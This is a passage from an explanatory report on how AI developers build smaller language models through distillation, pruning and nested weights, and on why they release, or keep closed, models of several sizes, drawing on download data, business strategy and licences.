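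*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a similar comparison at 32B. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had used reinforcement learning to turn its 671B model into R1, which reasons at length before answering. It then fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples generated with R1. To test whether a small model could do as well without those examples, DeepSeek also ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B. The 32B model distilled from R1 scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 and 57.2% on LiveCodeBench, while the one trained with reinforcement learning scored 47.0% and 40.2%.

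Later results make the gap look less fundamental. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested DeepSeek's distilled 32B model against DAPO-Qwen2.5-32B, which another team had trained from the same base model with a newer form of reinforcement learning. The DAPO model averaged 93.6% and the distilled one 91.4%, although on easier problems than AIME's. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that Mistral found distillation only about two points better on a 24B model. DeepSeek's 25-point gap on AIME may therefore be due as much to its reinforcement learning on the 32B model as to distillation.

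The case for using a teacher model is stronger for smaller models. DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning alone did not usefully improve the AIME scores of a 7B dense model and a 16B MoE model, which started to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. The same paper reports an exception. With reinforcement learning alone, a 7B model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own finished version.

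Distillation can also go wrong. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B on logic puzzles, using an 8B model as the teacher. Ordinary on-policy distillation helped at first, but the student's performance collapsed midway through training and never caught up with the teacher's. The paper's variant avoided the collapse, and its student eventually outperformed the teacher. On AIME 2024, the variant raised Qwen3-1.7B from 10% to above 41% in 150 updates, while reinforcement learning reached 35% after 240.

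### Pruning followed by distillation

A developer can make a 14B model from a trained 24B one, instead of starting from random weights, by removing the parts that contribute least and training what remains until its performance recovers. Nvidia worked out the standard recipe in its Minitron project. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) describes how Nvidia researchers cut the 15B Nemotron-4 to 8B, using 40 times fewer training tokens than the company's previous 8B model. The researchers recommended making layers narrower instead of removing whole layers, at least for models of up to 15B, and retraining with the teacher's probabilities alone (α = 1 in the formula above).

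*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) applied the recipe to other companies' models and cut Llama 3.1 8B roughly in half in two ways. One version kept all 32 layers but reduced both their inner width and the list of numbers passed between them, which went from 4,096 to 3,072. The other kept the full width but only 16 layers.

The version with fewer layers did not recover well. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) tested it after Nvidia had distilled it on about 94 billion tokens and the paper's researchers had fine-tuned it further. It kept about half its original score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and about a third on a programming test. The researchers warn that this is not a clean experiment because this model differed from their others in several ways. Still, the result fits Nvidia's advice, and it makes sense that a model with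 half as many layers would struggle with problems that take several steps.

Mistral, a French developer, has used the recipe for a whole family. Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Ministral 3*, describe how it made 14B, 8B and 3B models from the 24B Mistral Small 3.1:

1. Prune the 24B model to 14B.
2. Train the result to match the 24B model's probabilities, on texts of up to 16,384 tokens.
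3. Train one copy further on texts of up to 262,144 tokens. This becomes the 14B base model.
4. Prune the version from step 2 to 8B and repeat the process, then do the same for 3B.

Pruning itself takes little computation. Mistral ran a large batch of text through the model and recorded the values each layer computed. It first removed the layers whose outputs were smallest relative to their inputs. It then narrowed the model by using principal component analysis to find the directions in which the recorded values varied most, and kept only those directions. Finally, it removed the units with the weakest average activity from each feedforward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately.

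Mistral trained the Ministral models on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3. In Mistral's own tests, the 14B base model scored 74.9% on the trivia test TriviaQA and 67.6% on MATH, while Qwen3-14B scored 70.3% and 62.0%. Qwen3-14B scored slightly higher on three other tests.

The saving in computation is smaller than the token counts suggest, because the teacher has to process every token too. Training a 3B student takes about 18 billion operations per token, and running a 24B teacher takes another 48 billion. Unless Mistral found a way to store and reuse the teacher's probabilities, the teacher accounted for nearly three quarters of the computation. Training the 3B model would then have taken between a tenth and a third as much computation as training one from scratch on 36 trillion tokens, even though it used as little as a thirty-sixth of the text.

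A stronger teacher model can produce a worse student. Mistral also tried distilling the 14B model from Mistral Medium 3, which is larger and much more capable than Mistral Small 3.1, and got worse results during pretraining. Earlier research had found the same effect, known as the capacity gap. One possible explanation is that a very strong teacher makes distinctions that a small student cannot reproduce. After pretraining, the stronger teacher gave better results, so Mistral switched to it for fine-tuning. A family with several sizes is useful because the best teacher for a small model may be a medium-sized one.

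Pruning can also shrink MoE models by removing or merging experts. *SlimQwen* (2026) found that even a heavily pruned MoE model was a good starting point for further pretraining. The method of choosing which experts to remove made little difference after that pretraining, so the additional pretraining seems to matter more than exactly which experts are removed.

### Several sizes in one set of weights

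Nested models store a small model inside a larger one. *MatFormer* (2023) introduced the design for feedforward blocks, which account for around 60% of a language model's size and computation. The units in each block have a fixed order. The smallest model uses only the first few, the next size uses those and some more, and the largest uses all of them. Developers train the different sizes using the same weights, which pushes the most useful functions into the units that every size shares. Anyone can then extract a smaller model without further training by discarding the later units. They can also create models of intermediate size by using different sizes in different layers.

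Google used MatFormer in 2025 for Gemma 3n, a model for phones whose E4B version contained the smaller E2B. Google appears to have dropped this approach since. Gemma 4 also has an E2B and an E4B, but Google DeepMind lists a separate pretraining run for each, on different numbers of chips, and the two have different patterns of attention layers. Gemma 4 kept Gemma 3n's "per-layer embeddings", which are look-up tables. The E in the model names stands for "effective" parameters, meaning those outside these tables. Gemma 4's E2B has 5 billion parameters, of which 2.3 billion are effective.

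In *Nemotron Elastic*, Nvidia's researchers instead started with a finished 12B reasoning model and turned it into a nested one that also contained a 9B and a 6B model. Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Star Elastic* with Nemotron Nano v3, a 30B MoE model. They first ranked its experts, channels and other parts by importance. During training, a small network called a router learned which parts each size should use, and the original 30B model was the teacher for all three sizes.

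For the first 100 billion tokens, each size got a third of the training. For the remaining 60 billion, which used much longer texts, the 30B model got half, the 23B model 30% and the 12B model 20%. An equal split at this stage improved the smaller models but made the largest one worse, because the three models share weights and training each one changed those weights in conflicting ways.

| | 12B (2.0B active) | 23B (2.8B active) | 30B (3.6B active) | Original 30B |
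|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 78.5 | 85.6 | 88.5 | 87.9 |
| GPQA | 57.4 | 69.8 | 72.1 | 73.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 55.2 | 67.3 | 72.7 | 71.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 68.3 | 76.1 | 78.6 | 78.9 |

The largest model lost almost no performance by sharing its weights, and the 23B model performed nearly as well as the largest. The paper also claims that the nested models match or beat separately trained models of similar size. Its main table doesn't really test this, because the only outside model in it is Qwen3-30B-A3B and, according to a footnote, Nvidia never trained standalone 23B and 12B versions.

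Nesting saves storage: the three models fit in 58.9 GB at 16 bits per parameter, while separate files would take about 126 GB. It also lets software switch sizes partway through an answer. In Nvidia's tests, using the 23B model for the reasoning and the 30B model for the final answer worked best under most time limits.

The main weakness of nesting is the narrow range of model sizes it can produce. The smallest model in *Star Elastic* is about two fifths the size of the largest, and Taghibakhshi and colleagues describe a tenfold reduction as an open challenge. A developer could use nesting to make models for machines ranging from laptops to workstations, but not yet to make a phone model from a flagship that runs on a server.

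### What a small sibling costs once the flagship exists

The formula from the start of this section gives a rough comparison of the methods. The estimates below include the teacher's computation.

| Method | Example | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Llama 3.1 8B | 15T | 7 × 10^23 |
| Pruning and distillation | Ministral 3 8B | 1–3T | 1–3 × 10^23 |
| Nesting | Nemotron Nano v3 23B and 12B, together | 160B | about 5 × 10^21 |

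Nesting looks so cheap partly because these Nemotron models have few active parameters. Nvidia's headline figure for both papers, a 360-fold saving over training from scratch, is measured in tokens, not operations. The introduction to *Nemotron Elastic* gives the saving as "up to 40×" without explaining the difference. Even so, all three methods cost far less than training a large flagship. At a rental price of $2.50 per GPU hour, Llama 3.1 8B would have cost about $3.7 million to train and the 405B model about $77 million.

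Distillation after pretraining barely affects the total compute needed to make a small model. Pretraining Qwen3-8B took about 1.7 × 10^24 operations, which would take one Nvidia H100 chip more than a million hours at typical efficiency. On-policy distillation took 1,800 hours, less than 0.2% of that, and the 16,000 hours it saved over reinforcement learning were less than 2%. A developer that wants cheaper small models has to save on pretraining, as Mistral and Nvidia do.

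Small models also take up researchers' time. Mistral found that its 3B model was more sensitive to training settings than the 8B and 14B models. After ordinary fine-tuning on examples of reasoning, the 3B model's answers were rambling and repetitive, and some never ended, so Mistral had to distil it from another reasoning model before training could continue.

Every method except the first starts from a larger model. Distillation can cheaply pass a flagship's abilities to smaller models, but a developer must first train the flagship. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly concludes that further advances may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

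### What a student cannot inherit

Small models lose some abilities much faster than others. The Ministral family shows this well, because all three students had the same 24B teacher. These are the scores of the base models:

| Test | 24B teacher | 14B | 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
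| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 34.4 | 29.9 | 25.8 | 21.9 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 51.3 | 43.6 | 35.7 | 23.3 |

The 3B model beat its teacher at written mathematics but scored a quarter lower on TriviaQA and more than a third lower on Natural Questions, with the largest drop on MathVista. The improvement in mathematics may have come from newer training text or from the version of the teacher that Mistral used. Liu and colleagues found that distilling from a fine-tuned teacher instead of a base model made students much better at mathematics and programming but hardly changed their scores on knowledge tests.

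Smaller models would lose factual knowledge most because each fact needs its own space in the weights, and a 3B model has an eighth as much space as a 24B one. Knowing one footballer's birthplace does not help with another's, whereas a method for solving equations works on many problems.

Distillation can also leave a student worse at recalling facts, as He and colleagues found with a 1B model from the OLMo 2 family. When the student started from random weights, moderate distillation improved both its reasoning and its recall. But when it had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, distillation improved only its reasoning, and its recall was worse than after ordinary training on the same text.

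The researchers traced this to the teacher's confidence. They sorted factual questions into five groups by how certain the 7B teacher was of the answer. By the end of pretraining, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the most certain group and 5% in the least certain, so the facts it still lacked were mostly those where the teacher spread its probability over many answers. For the least certain group, distillation pushed the student towards the right answer only about half as strongly as training on the text alone would have.

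They addressed this by using the teacher only for tokens on which it was confident and ordinary training for the rest. With the 7B teacher, this raised the average reasoning score by 71% over ordinary training and lowered factual recall by one percentage point, a gap that disappeared after fine-tuning. So part of the loss comes from the training method, and developers can avoid that part. The experiment doesn't show that a 1B model could hold as many facts as a 7B one.

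Reasoning does not transfer completely either. DeepSeek trained all its students on the same 800,000 examples, yet on AIME 2024 the 1.5B model scored 28.9%, the 7B model 55.5% and the 32B model 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1. Gemma 4's smallest and largest models follow simple instructions almost equally well (94.6% and 98.9% on IFEval), but score 37.5% and 89.2% on AIME 2026.

Missing facts are at least easier to replace, because a model can look them up. Google DeepMind tested two of the Gemma 4 models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, with and without a search tool. Search raised the 31B model's score from 19.5% to 26.5%. It almost doubled the 26B MoE model's score, from 8.7% to 17.2%, which is close to the 31B model's score without search.

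## Why developers release several sizes

Smaller versions are fairly cheap to make once a developer has a flagship model, but the developer still has to train, test and support models that it mostly gives away. One possible reason is that small models reach more people, some of whom later pay the developer for something else. A range of sizes can also be useful in engineering and bring prestige. The evidence for these motives is uneven, and some of them better explain why a company would release an open model at all than why it would release several sizes.

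### What people download

The most detailed figures for language models come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracked Hugging Face downloads of about 1,500 models between November 2023 and March 2026. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about 75% of the downloads, and the 7–9B class alone accounted for a third of all downloads. The report classifies mixture-of-experts (MoE) models by total parameters, so Qwen3-30B-A3B counts as a 30B model.

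Their list of the ten most downloaded models in each class, from 23 May 2026, shows how widely Qwen has spread:

| Size class | Most downloaded model | Its downloads | Downloads of the tenth model | Qwen models in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1B | Qwen3-0.6B | 108M | 11.8M | 4 |
| 1–5B | Qwen3-VL-2B | 206.8M | 39.4M | 7 |
| 7–9B | Llama 3.1 8B | 152.4M | 30.2M | 4 |
| 10–50B | gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 68.3M | 15.5M | 4 |
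| 50–100B | Llama 3.1 70B | 21.6M | 3.4M | 3 |
| 100–250B | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 37.8M | 3.5M | 4 |
| Over 250B | DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8M | 3.8M | 1 |

Qwen accounts for 44% of downloads of models below 10B parameters, while DeepSeek accounts for 47% of downloads of models above 250B. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models between 0.6B and 8B had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot AI, Nvidia and OpenAI combined (32.8 million).

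Other data seem to show a shift towards large models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied 851,000 models of every kind on Hugging Face, including image and speech models. The mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million.

A few downloads of a very large model can raise the mean size of downloaded models without changing the median. If 97 people download a 0.4B model and three download the 671B DeepSeek-R1, the mean is 20.5B and the median is still 0.4B. Something close to this probably happened in 2025. The mean was only 1.76B in 2024, before R1 came out, and R1 received 2.8% of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Multiplying that share by R1's size gives about 19B, nearly the whole 2025 mean, although the two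 figures come from slightly different samples.

Longpre and colleagues interpret the widening gap as a sign of inequality between a few users who can run huge models and typical developers who lack the computing power. The median alone doesn't show this, because many downloads are of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search engines and work well at very small sizes. Someone who downloads one may still own a large server. According to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese article on Hugging Face's summer report, one embedding model had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months.

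In the same Hugging Face report, models under 1B have 83% of all downloads among those that state their size, and models above 100B have about 1%. Embedding models also help to explain this more extreme split, which theCUBE Research cites as evidence that small models dominate. Lambert and Brand leave embedding models out, so their 75% is a better guide to families of language models.

### What downloads miss

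Downloads are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts requests from programs and people alike, and software developers often use small models in automated tests because they load quickly. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, whose tests regularly download a 125-million-parameter model that few people use. A cloud company, meanwhile, can download a large model once and serve it to millions of customers. Both problems make small models look more popular relative to large ones than they are.

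To reduce the first problem, Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day and ignored models more than a year old. By this measure, DeepSeek received 9.6% of recent downloads and Qwen 4.6%. In Lambert and Brand's counts, by contrast, Qwen was far ahead of DeepSeek by September 2025. The stricter measure probably understates Qwen's share, because it counts repackaged copies under whoever repackaged them. One such copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B alone accounted for 0.9% of the downloads. Even so, the size of Qwen's lead depends on the counting method.

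Another measure is how many tokens people process with each model. OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to models from many companies, gave Lambert and Brand monthly figures for its ten most popular open models. Large models account for most of the tokens. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 had as much as 75.6% in June 2025 and still had 31.1% in January 2026. By then Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309B model that was a month old, had reached 27.2%. Meta's share fell from 37.4% to zero between January and August 2025, although Llama 3.1 8B was still the most downloaded model of its size the following spring.

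OpenRouter's data are biased against small models, whereas download counts are biased towards them. *State of AI* (2026), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, covers 100 trillion tokens and reports that models under 15B were losing share while those between 15B and 70B were gaining it. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a response on the Mozilla.ai blog, argues that people often run small models on their own hardware, where OpenRouter cannot count the tokens. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter because it has a limited user base and favours models that have no paid service elsewhere. The monthly top-ten lists also put a developer like Alibaba at a disadvantage, since usage spread over a dozen sizes might leave none of them in the top ten.

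To compare models of different sizes more fairly, Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM:

RAM = the model's downloads t days after release ÷ the tenth-highest count in its size class at the same age

Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days, compared with 500,000 for the tenth-highest count in its class. Its RAM, the ratio of those two numbers, was 4.8. The 35B model scored 8.0, the 122B model 7.3 and the 397B flagship 10.1. The family did well at every size, so automated downloads of tiny models cannot fully explain its popularity.

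RAM is less useful for predicting lasting success. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored below 1 throughout the period that Lambert and Brand monitored, but by May 2026 it had the fourth-highest download total of any model above 250B parameters. Most of its downloads presumably came after the monitored period.

### Becoming the model that others build on

Alibaba presents its range of sizes as a way to reach more people. In China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025), Ye Jieping, a vice-president of the company's cloud business, said that Qwen had achieved "full-scale" open-sourcing, with models of every size and for text, images and other kinds of data. The commercial argument is that popularity leads to more popularity. Rai (2026) explains in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that a broad family attracts developers, whose adapted versions attract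 more users.

The number of derivatives fits this account. Lambert and Brand count a model as a derivative if its Hugging Face page names the model it was adapted from and it has more than five downloads, excluding copies that only change the file format. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face had 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, according to Constellation Research. By the end of November Qwen had more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). Alibaba claimed over 300,000 in August, but it may have included other sites, such as its own ModelScope, or used a looser definition.

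Outsiders can also add the most to small models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared official releases with the best versions that others had fine-tuned from them. The best derivatives often matched or beat the originals in every size class, and the improvement was largest for small models. Some of this may be luck, because people make far more derivatives of small models, and the best of 1,000 attempts will usually look better than the best of ten. The developer benefits either way, because other people are improving its models for free.

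Once a model family becomes the default, it also tends to stay the default. Lambert (2026) writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that many companies set up an open model once and never replace it if it works well enough. A team that already uses a 4B Qwen model on a laptop also has a reason to choose a larger Qwen model for its server, because the two share a tokenizer and usually use the same prompt format.

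The effect does not last for ever, though. Meta's share of new derivatives fell from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026. People kept downloading Llama 3.1 8B for existing projects but started new ones with something else. A wide range of sizes did not preserve Meta's share once its newer models disappointed people, and Llama 4 had no model small enough for an ordinary laptop.

It is hard to tell how much of Qwen's success comes from its range of sizes. Lambert and Brand attribute Llama 3's popularity partly to its range, but they don't test this. Alibaba has also released more than 460 open models, according to Rai, and it updates them often and gives most of them permissive licences. A developer that copied only the range of sizes might do much worse. 腾讯科技 reports that 85.6% of all models on Hugging Face, large and small, have fewer than 200 downloads.

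### Selling cloud services, chips and phones

A company gains more from having many people use its models if it has something else to sell. Two products are complements if buying one makes people want more of the other, so a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. Printers and ink are complements, and a company that sells ink can profit from cheap printers. In the same way, a company that sells computing power can profit from free models.

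A business willing to spend $10,000 a month on an automated help desk can spend all of it on computing if the model is free, but at most $6,000 if the model costs $4,000. Offering several sizes also brings in customers with smaller budgets. A shop that would spend only $500 a month cannot rent the eight-GPU server that a flagship model needs, but it might rent part of one GPU for a 9B model.

In Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026), Tsai, the company's chairman, says that Qwen is open and that Alibaba makes money when people train and run their models on its cloud. He says companies that only make models struggle to earn anything from open ones. Six months later, Alibaba (2026) again said that Qwen's popularity brings in cloud sales. It reported quarterly cloud and computing revenue of $7.1 billion, up 45% from a year earlier, and $1.8 billion from AI products.

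Those results are consistent with Tsai's explanation, but also with others. Alibaba does not publish how much its customers spend on running Qwen, and demand for AI computing was rising quickly around the world. The Financial Times' *China’s Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* reports that most of the company's AI-related cloud revenue comes from renting out GPUs, which customers can use for any model. Customers can also run Qwen on a competitor's cloud, in which case the competitor earns the revenue from a model that Alibaba paid to make.

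The argument is weakest for the smallest sizes. Someone who runs Qwen3.5-2B on a phone does not need Alibaba's cloud. A model like this can help sell cloud services only indirectly, by getting developers used to Qwen before they need a larger model.

Nvidia has a more direct interest in open models, because it sells chips to most of the companies that run them, whichever cloud they use. In the first seven months of 2026, Nvidia and AMD, its main competitor in graphics chips, each published more than 200 new model repositories on Hugging Face, more than anyone else. According to 腾讯科技, Hugging Face's analysts said many of these were optimised for the companies' own chips and interpreted them as showcases for the hardware.

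Nvidia also has a reason to want models of several sizes. In August 2026, it released the roughly 30B Nemotron 3.5 Lightning together with NeMo Switchyard, software that sends different tasks to different models. Switchyard is meant for companies that use several models and choose between them according to cost, speed and ability. These companies need small models as well as large ones, but the models don't all have to come from Nvidia. AMD has mostly published converted versions of other developers' very large models and has released no original base model above 100B this year.

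Google's motives are harder to establish. Tsai puts it in the same group as Alibaba because it also has a cloud business and sells applications, but that is a competitor's view. In 2025, Google announced that Gemma 3n had the same architecture as the next version of Gemini Nano, the model built into Android phones. Outside developers who work with Gemma 3n therefore gain experience with a design they will also find on Android. Google may hope that this leads to better Android apps, as it hoped when it made the operating system open source, but this is an inference from its products.

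### Giving away small models to sell large ones

A developer can also use free models to sell a better one. Economists call it versioning when a company offers a product at several levels of quality so that the customers who value it most pay the most. Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian described the strategy for software and other information goods in *Information Rules* (1998). A family with free small models and a paid flagship is an extreme form of it.

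The main risk is that customers will be satisfied with the free version. A customer who compares the two will pay for the flagship only if:

price of the flagship ≤ value of the flagship − value of the best free alternative

A law firm might get $1,000 a month of value from the flagship and $400 from a free 27B model, after paying for the hardware to run the free model. The developer could then charge the firm at most $600 a month for the flagship. If the next free model is worth $700 a month to the firm, that limit drops to $300. A developer that improves its free models faster than its flagship will therefore lose revenue.

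A developer that keeps every size closed still has to compete with other developers' free models. If Google already offers a free model worth $400 to the law firm, Alibaba can charge only $600 for its flagship, whether or not it releases an equally good small model. Alibaba therefore gives up nothing by releasing one, and may gain a customer who later moves up to the flagship. Competition can thus push developers to give away the sizes that their competitors already give away.

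Google's behaviour fits this well. It charges for its large Gemini models, while the largest Gemma 4 model has only 31 billion parameters, and almost none of Google's downloads on Hugging Face are of models above 70B. Alibaba is a weaker fit because in August 2026 it published the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, which makes little sense if its small models exist to promote a paid large one. But it then kept Qwen4-Max proprietary, and the Financial Times reports that it now wants to earn more from proprietary models instead of mainly renting out GPUs. Versioning may therefore be a more important motive for Alibaba now than when it built up its range of sizes.

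### Technical uses of small models

A small model can also speed up a large one by serving as its draft model in speculative decoding. The small model proposes tokens, and the large model can check five of them in hardly more time than it takes to generate one.

The check compares the probability q that the draft model gave its proposed token with the probability p that the large model gives it. If p is at least as large as q, the software accepts the token. Otherwise, it accepts the token with probability p ÷ q. For example, if the draft model gave "Paris" 60% and the large model gives it 45%, the software keeps "Paris" three times out of four. After the first rejection, it discards the remaining proposals and picks a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the draft model did. The rule is designed to give the final text exactly the same probabilities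 as text from the large model alone, so the method does not lower quality.

Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias, who introduced the method at Google in 2022, also worked out the gain. If the software accepts each proposed token with probability a, and the draft model proposes k tokens at a time, then:

tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

speed-up = tokens per pass ÷ (1 + k × c)

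Here c is the time the draft model takes for one token, as a fraction of the time the large model takes for one pass. A bigger draft model makes better guesses, which increases a, but it also takes longer, which increases c. The researchers tested this on translation with an 11B model from Google's T5 family and three smaller T5 models as drafts:

| Draft model | Share of tokens accepted | Speed-up |
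|---|---|---|
| 77M | 75% | 3.4× |
| 250M | 80% | 2.8× |
| 800M | 82% | 1.7× |

The smallest draft model was the most useful, even though the software rejected its guesses most often. A family with one very small model therefore suits speculative decoding, especially since the simplest version of the method requires both models to use the same tokenizer.

But providing draft models for speculative decoding is probably a minor reason for releasing several sizes today. A developer can instead train a small extra component that predicts several tokens ahead and publish it as part of the large model, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-35B-A3B. Moonshot has no family of small Kimi K3 models, yet speculative decoding tripled K3's speed in vLLM's tests. And a company that only wanted a faster flagship could use a draft model on its own servers without releasing it.

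Developers also train small models as trial runs that use relatively little compute. Before training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta trained many models of between 40 million and 16 billion parameters, using at most 10^22 operations for each. It used the results to estimate that the best size for its compute budget was about 402 billion parameters. These trial models were separate from the ones Meta released, and training Llama 3.1 8B took about 72 times as many operations as the largest trial. Trial runs explain why every developer trains small models, but not why some developers spend much more to turn small models into finished products.

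A released model can occasionally serve as a trial for a later family. Alibaba used the design planned for Qwen4 in the 125B Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which came out months before Qwen4. This gave the makers of programs such as vLLM time to support the new design, and it would have shown Alibaba any problems before most of the Qwen4 family was out. Alibaba may have intended the release as a trial, but this is a guess.

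### Reputation, recruitment and investors

Openness can help a company attract researchers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that publishing models and papers earned the company respect, and that technical staff found it rewarding when others built on their work. He considered open source more cultural than commercial. He was discussing openness in general, though, and DeepSeek gained its reputation mainly through its largest models.

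A stronger argument is that small models give a developer standing among researchers, because universities can rarely afford to train or modify a flagship. Lambert observes that researchers in the United States and China used to experiment on Llama and now use Qwen by default. Their findings can help the developer improve its next generation of models, and he believes this happened with Llama, though Meta didn't say how. He gives no figures for this benefit.

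Smaller models can also attract publicity. Qwen3.8-27B received more than 13,000 likes in its first month, which 凤凰网科技 describes as the fastest rise in popularity of any model on Hugging Face. But likes mostly measure interest in new releases, and only one model was among both the 25 most liked and the 25 most downloaded in Hugging Face's summer figures.

Investors probably care more about a developer's flagship than its smaller models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that Chinese developers focus on benchmark scores because they have to show they are keeping up with the best systems to raise money and win users. A good 4B model does little for a company in that position. Alibaba can pay for small models with money from its other businesses, while a start-up may have to put nearly all its resources into one large model.

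### How DeepSeek and Moonshot did well with few sizes

This difference in funding helps explain why some successful developers have no broad family. According to 腾讯科技, models above 70B account for nearly all of MiniMax's downloads this year, 88% of Moonshot's and 55% of DeepSeek's, compared with 14% of Nvidia's and 9% of Meta's.

Most people use these large models through a hosting service, where they pay by the token and do not need their own powerful machine. They can also switch easily, so quality and price matter more than whether the developer offers other sizes. DeepSeek and Moonshot have competed well on those terms. The RAM of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 rose from 1.6 a week after release to 9.6 after 90 days, so people kept adopting it after the initial publicity. Lambert was surprised to find that competitors had clearly beaten Qwen at the largest sizes.

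Third parties also help make large models easier to run. By July 2026, Hugging Face had versions of Kimi K3 in GGUF, the file format llama.cpp uses for quantized models. Hugging Face's analysts think such tools have reduced the need for developers to start with small models and work upwards. However, even quantized versions of K3 are too large for an ordinary laptop.

DeepSeek found another way to offer smaller models. When it released R1 in January 2025, it also released six Qwen and Llama models that it had distilled from R1. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026, almost exactly as many as R1. DeepSeek therefore reached people with modest hardware without pretraining a small model, but only because Alibaba had already released Qwen and Meta had released Llama.

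A single large model's success can also be brief. DeepSeek's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell by more than half in the seven months to January 2026, as users moved to newer models from Xiaomi and others. Qwen's small models have kept their users longer. Qwen2.5-1.5B, released in September 2024, was still the second most downloaded model in its class in May 2026.

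## Which sizes developers keep closed, and on what terms they open the rest

Google, OpenAI and Meta publish small or older models and charge for access to their best ones. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and, since 1 December 2026, Amazon publish their largest models as well. Alibaba has done both within four months. The table shows where each developer stood in early December 2026.

| Developer | Largest open-weight model | Most capable closed model | Licence for the open weights |
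|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | none | Claude Fable 5.2 | – |
| Google | Gemma 4 31B | Gemini 4 | Apache 2.0 |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-6.2 Astra | Apache 2.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open (816B) | Muse Wonder Full | Meta's own |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max (2.4T) | Qwen4-Max | varies, Apache 2.0 for most sizes |
| Amazon | Ergo (1.1T) | older Nova models | Amazon's own |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro (1.6T) | none | MIT |
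| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro (2.8T) | none | Moonshot's own (for K3) |

Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard software licences that let people use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notices. Developers' own licences add conditions.

### Google and OpenAI stop at one graphics card

Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models and keeps its Gemini models closed. The largest Gemma 4 model at launch had 31 billion parameters, which take about 19 GB at 4-bit precision and fit on a high-end consumer graphics card.

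OpenAI published no language model weights between GPT-2 in 2019 and August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. It stored most of the weights at about 4 bits each so that the smaller model would run in 16 GB of memory and the larger one on a single 80 GB data-centre GPU.

Google and OpenAI publish weights only for models up to roughly the size that fits on one GPU, which would fit a strategy of giving away small models to sell large ones. But size is not their only criterion, since both also sell small, cheap models, such as Gemini Flash-Lite and the "mini" versions of GPT, without publishing the weights or even the parameter counts.

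### Alibaba's moving limit

Alibaba has usually published most of a generation and sold its top model, under the name Plus or Max, only through an API.

| Generation | Largest open-weight model | API-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (from September 2024) | 72B | Qwen2.5-Max |
| Qwen3 (from April 2025) | 235B, later a 480B coding model | Qwen3-Max (over 1T) |
| Qwen3.5 (from February 2026) | 397B | Qwen3.5-Plus |
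| Qwen3.8 (August 2026) | 2.4T (Qwen3.8-Max) | none larger |
| Qwen4 (from November 2026) | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Qwen4-Max |

Alibaba's open Qwen models grew larger with each generation until Qwen3.8, when it opened its flagship too. With Qwen4, it kept the flagship closed again, and the gap between the flagship and the open models is much wider than before. Alibaba may release larger open Qwen4 models later, but its shift towards revenue from proprietary models makes an open Qwen4-Max less likely.

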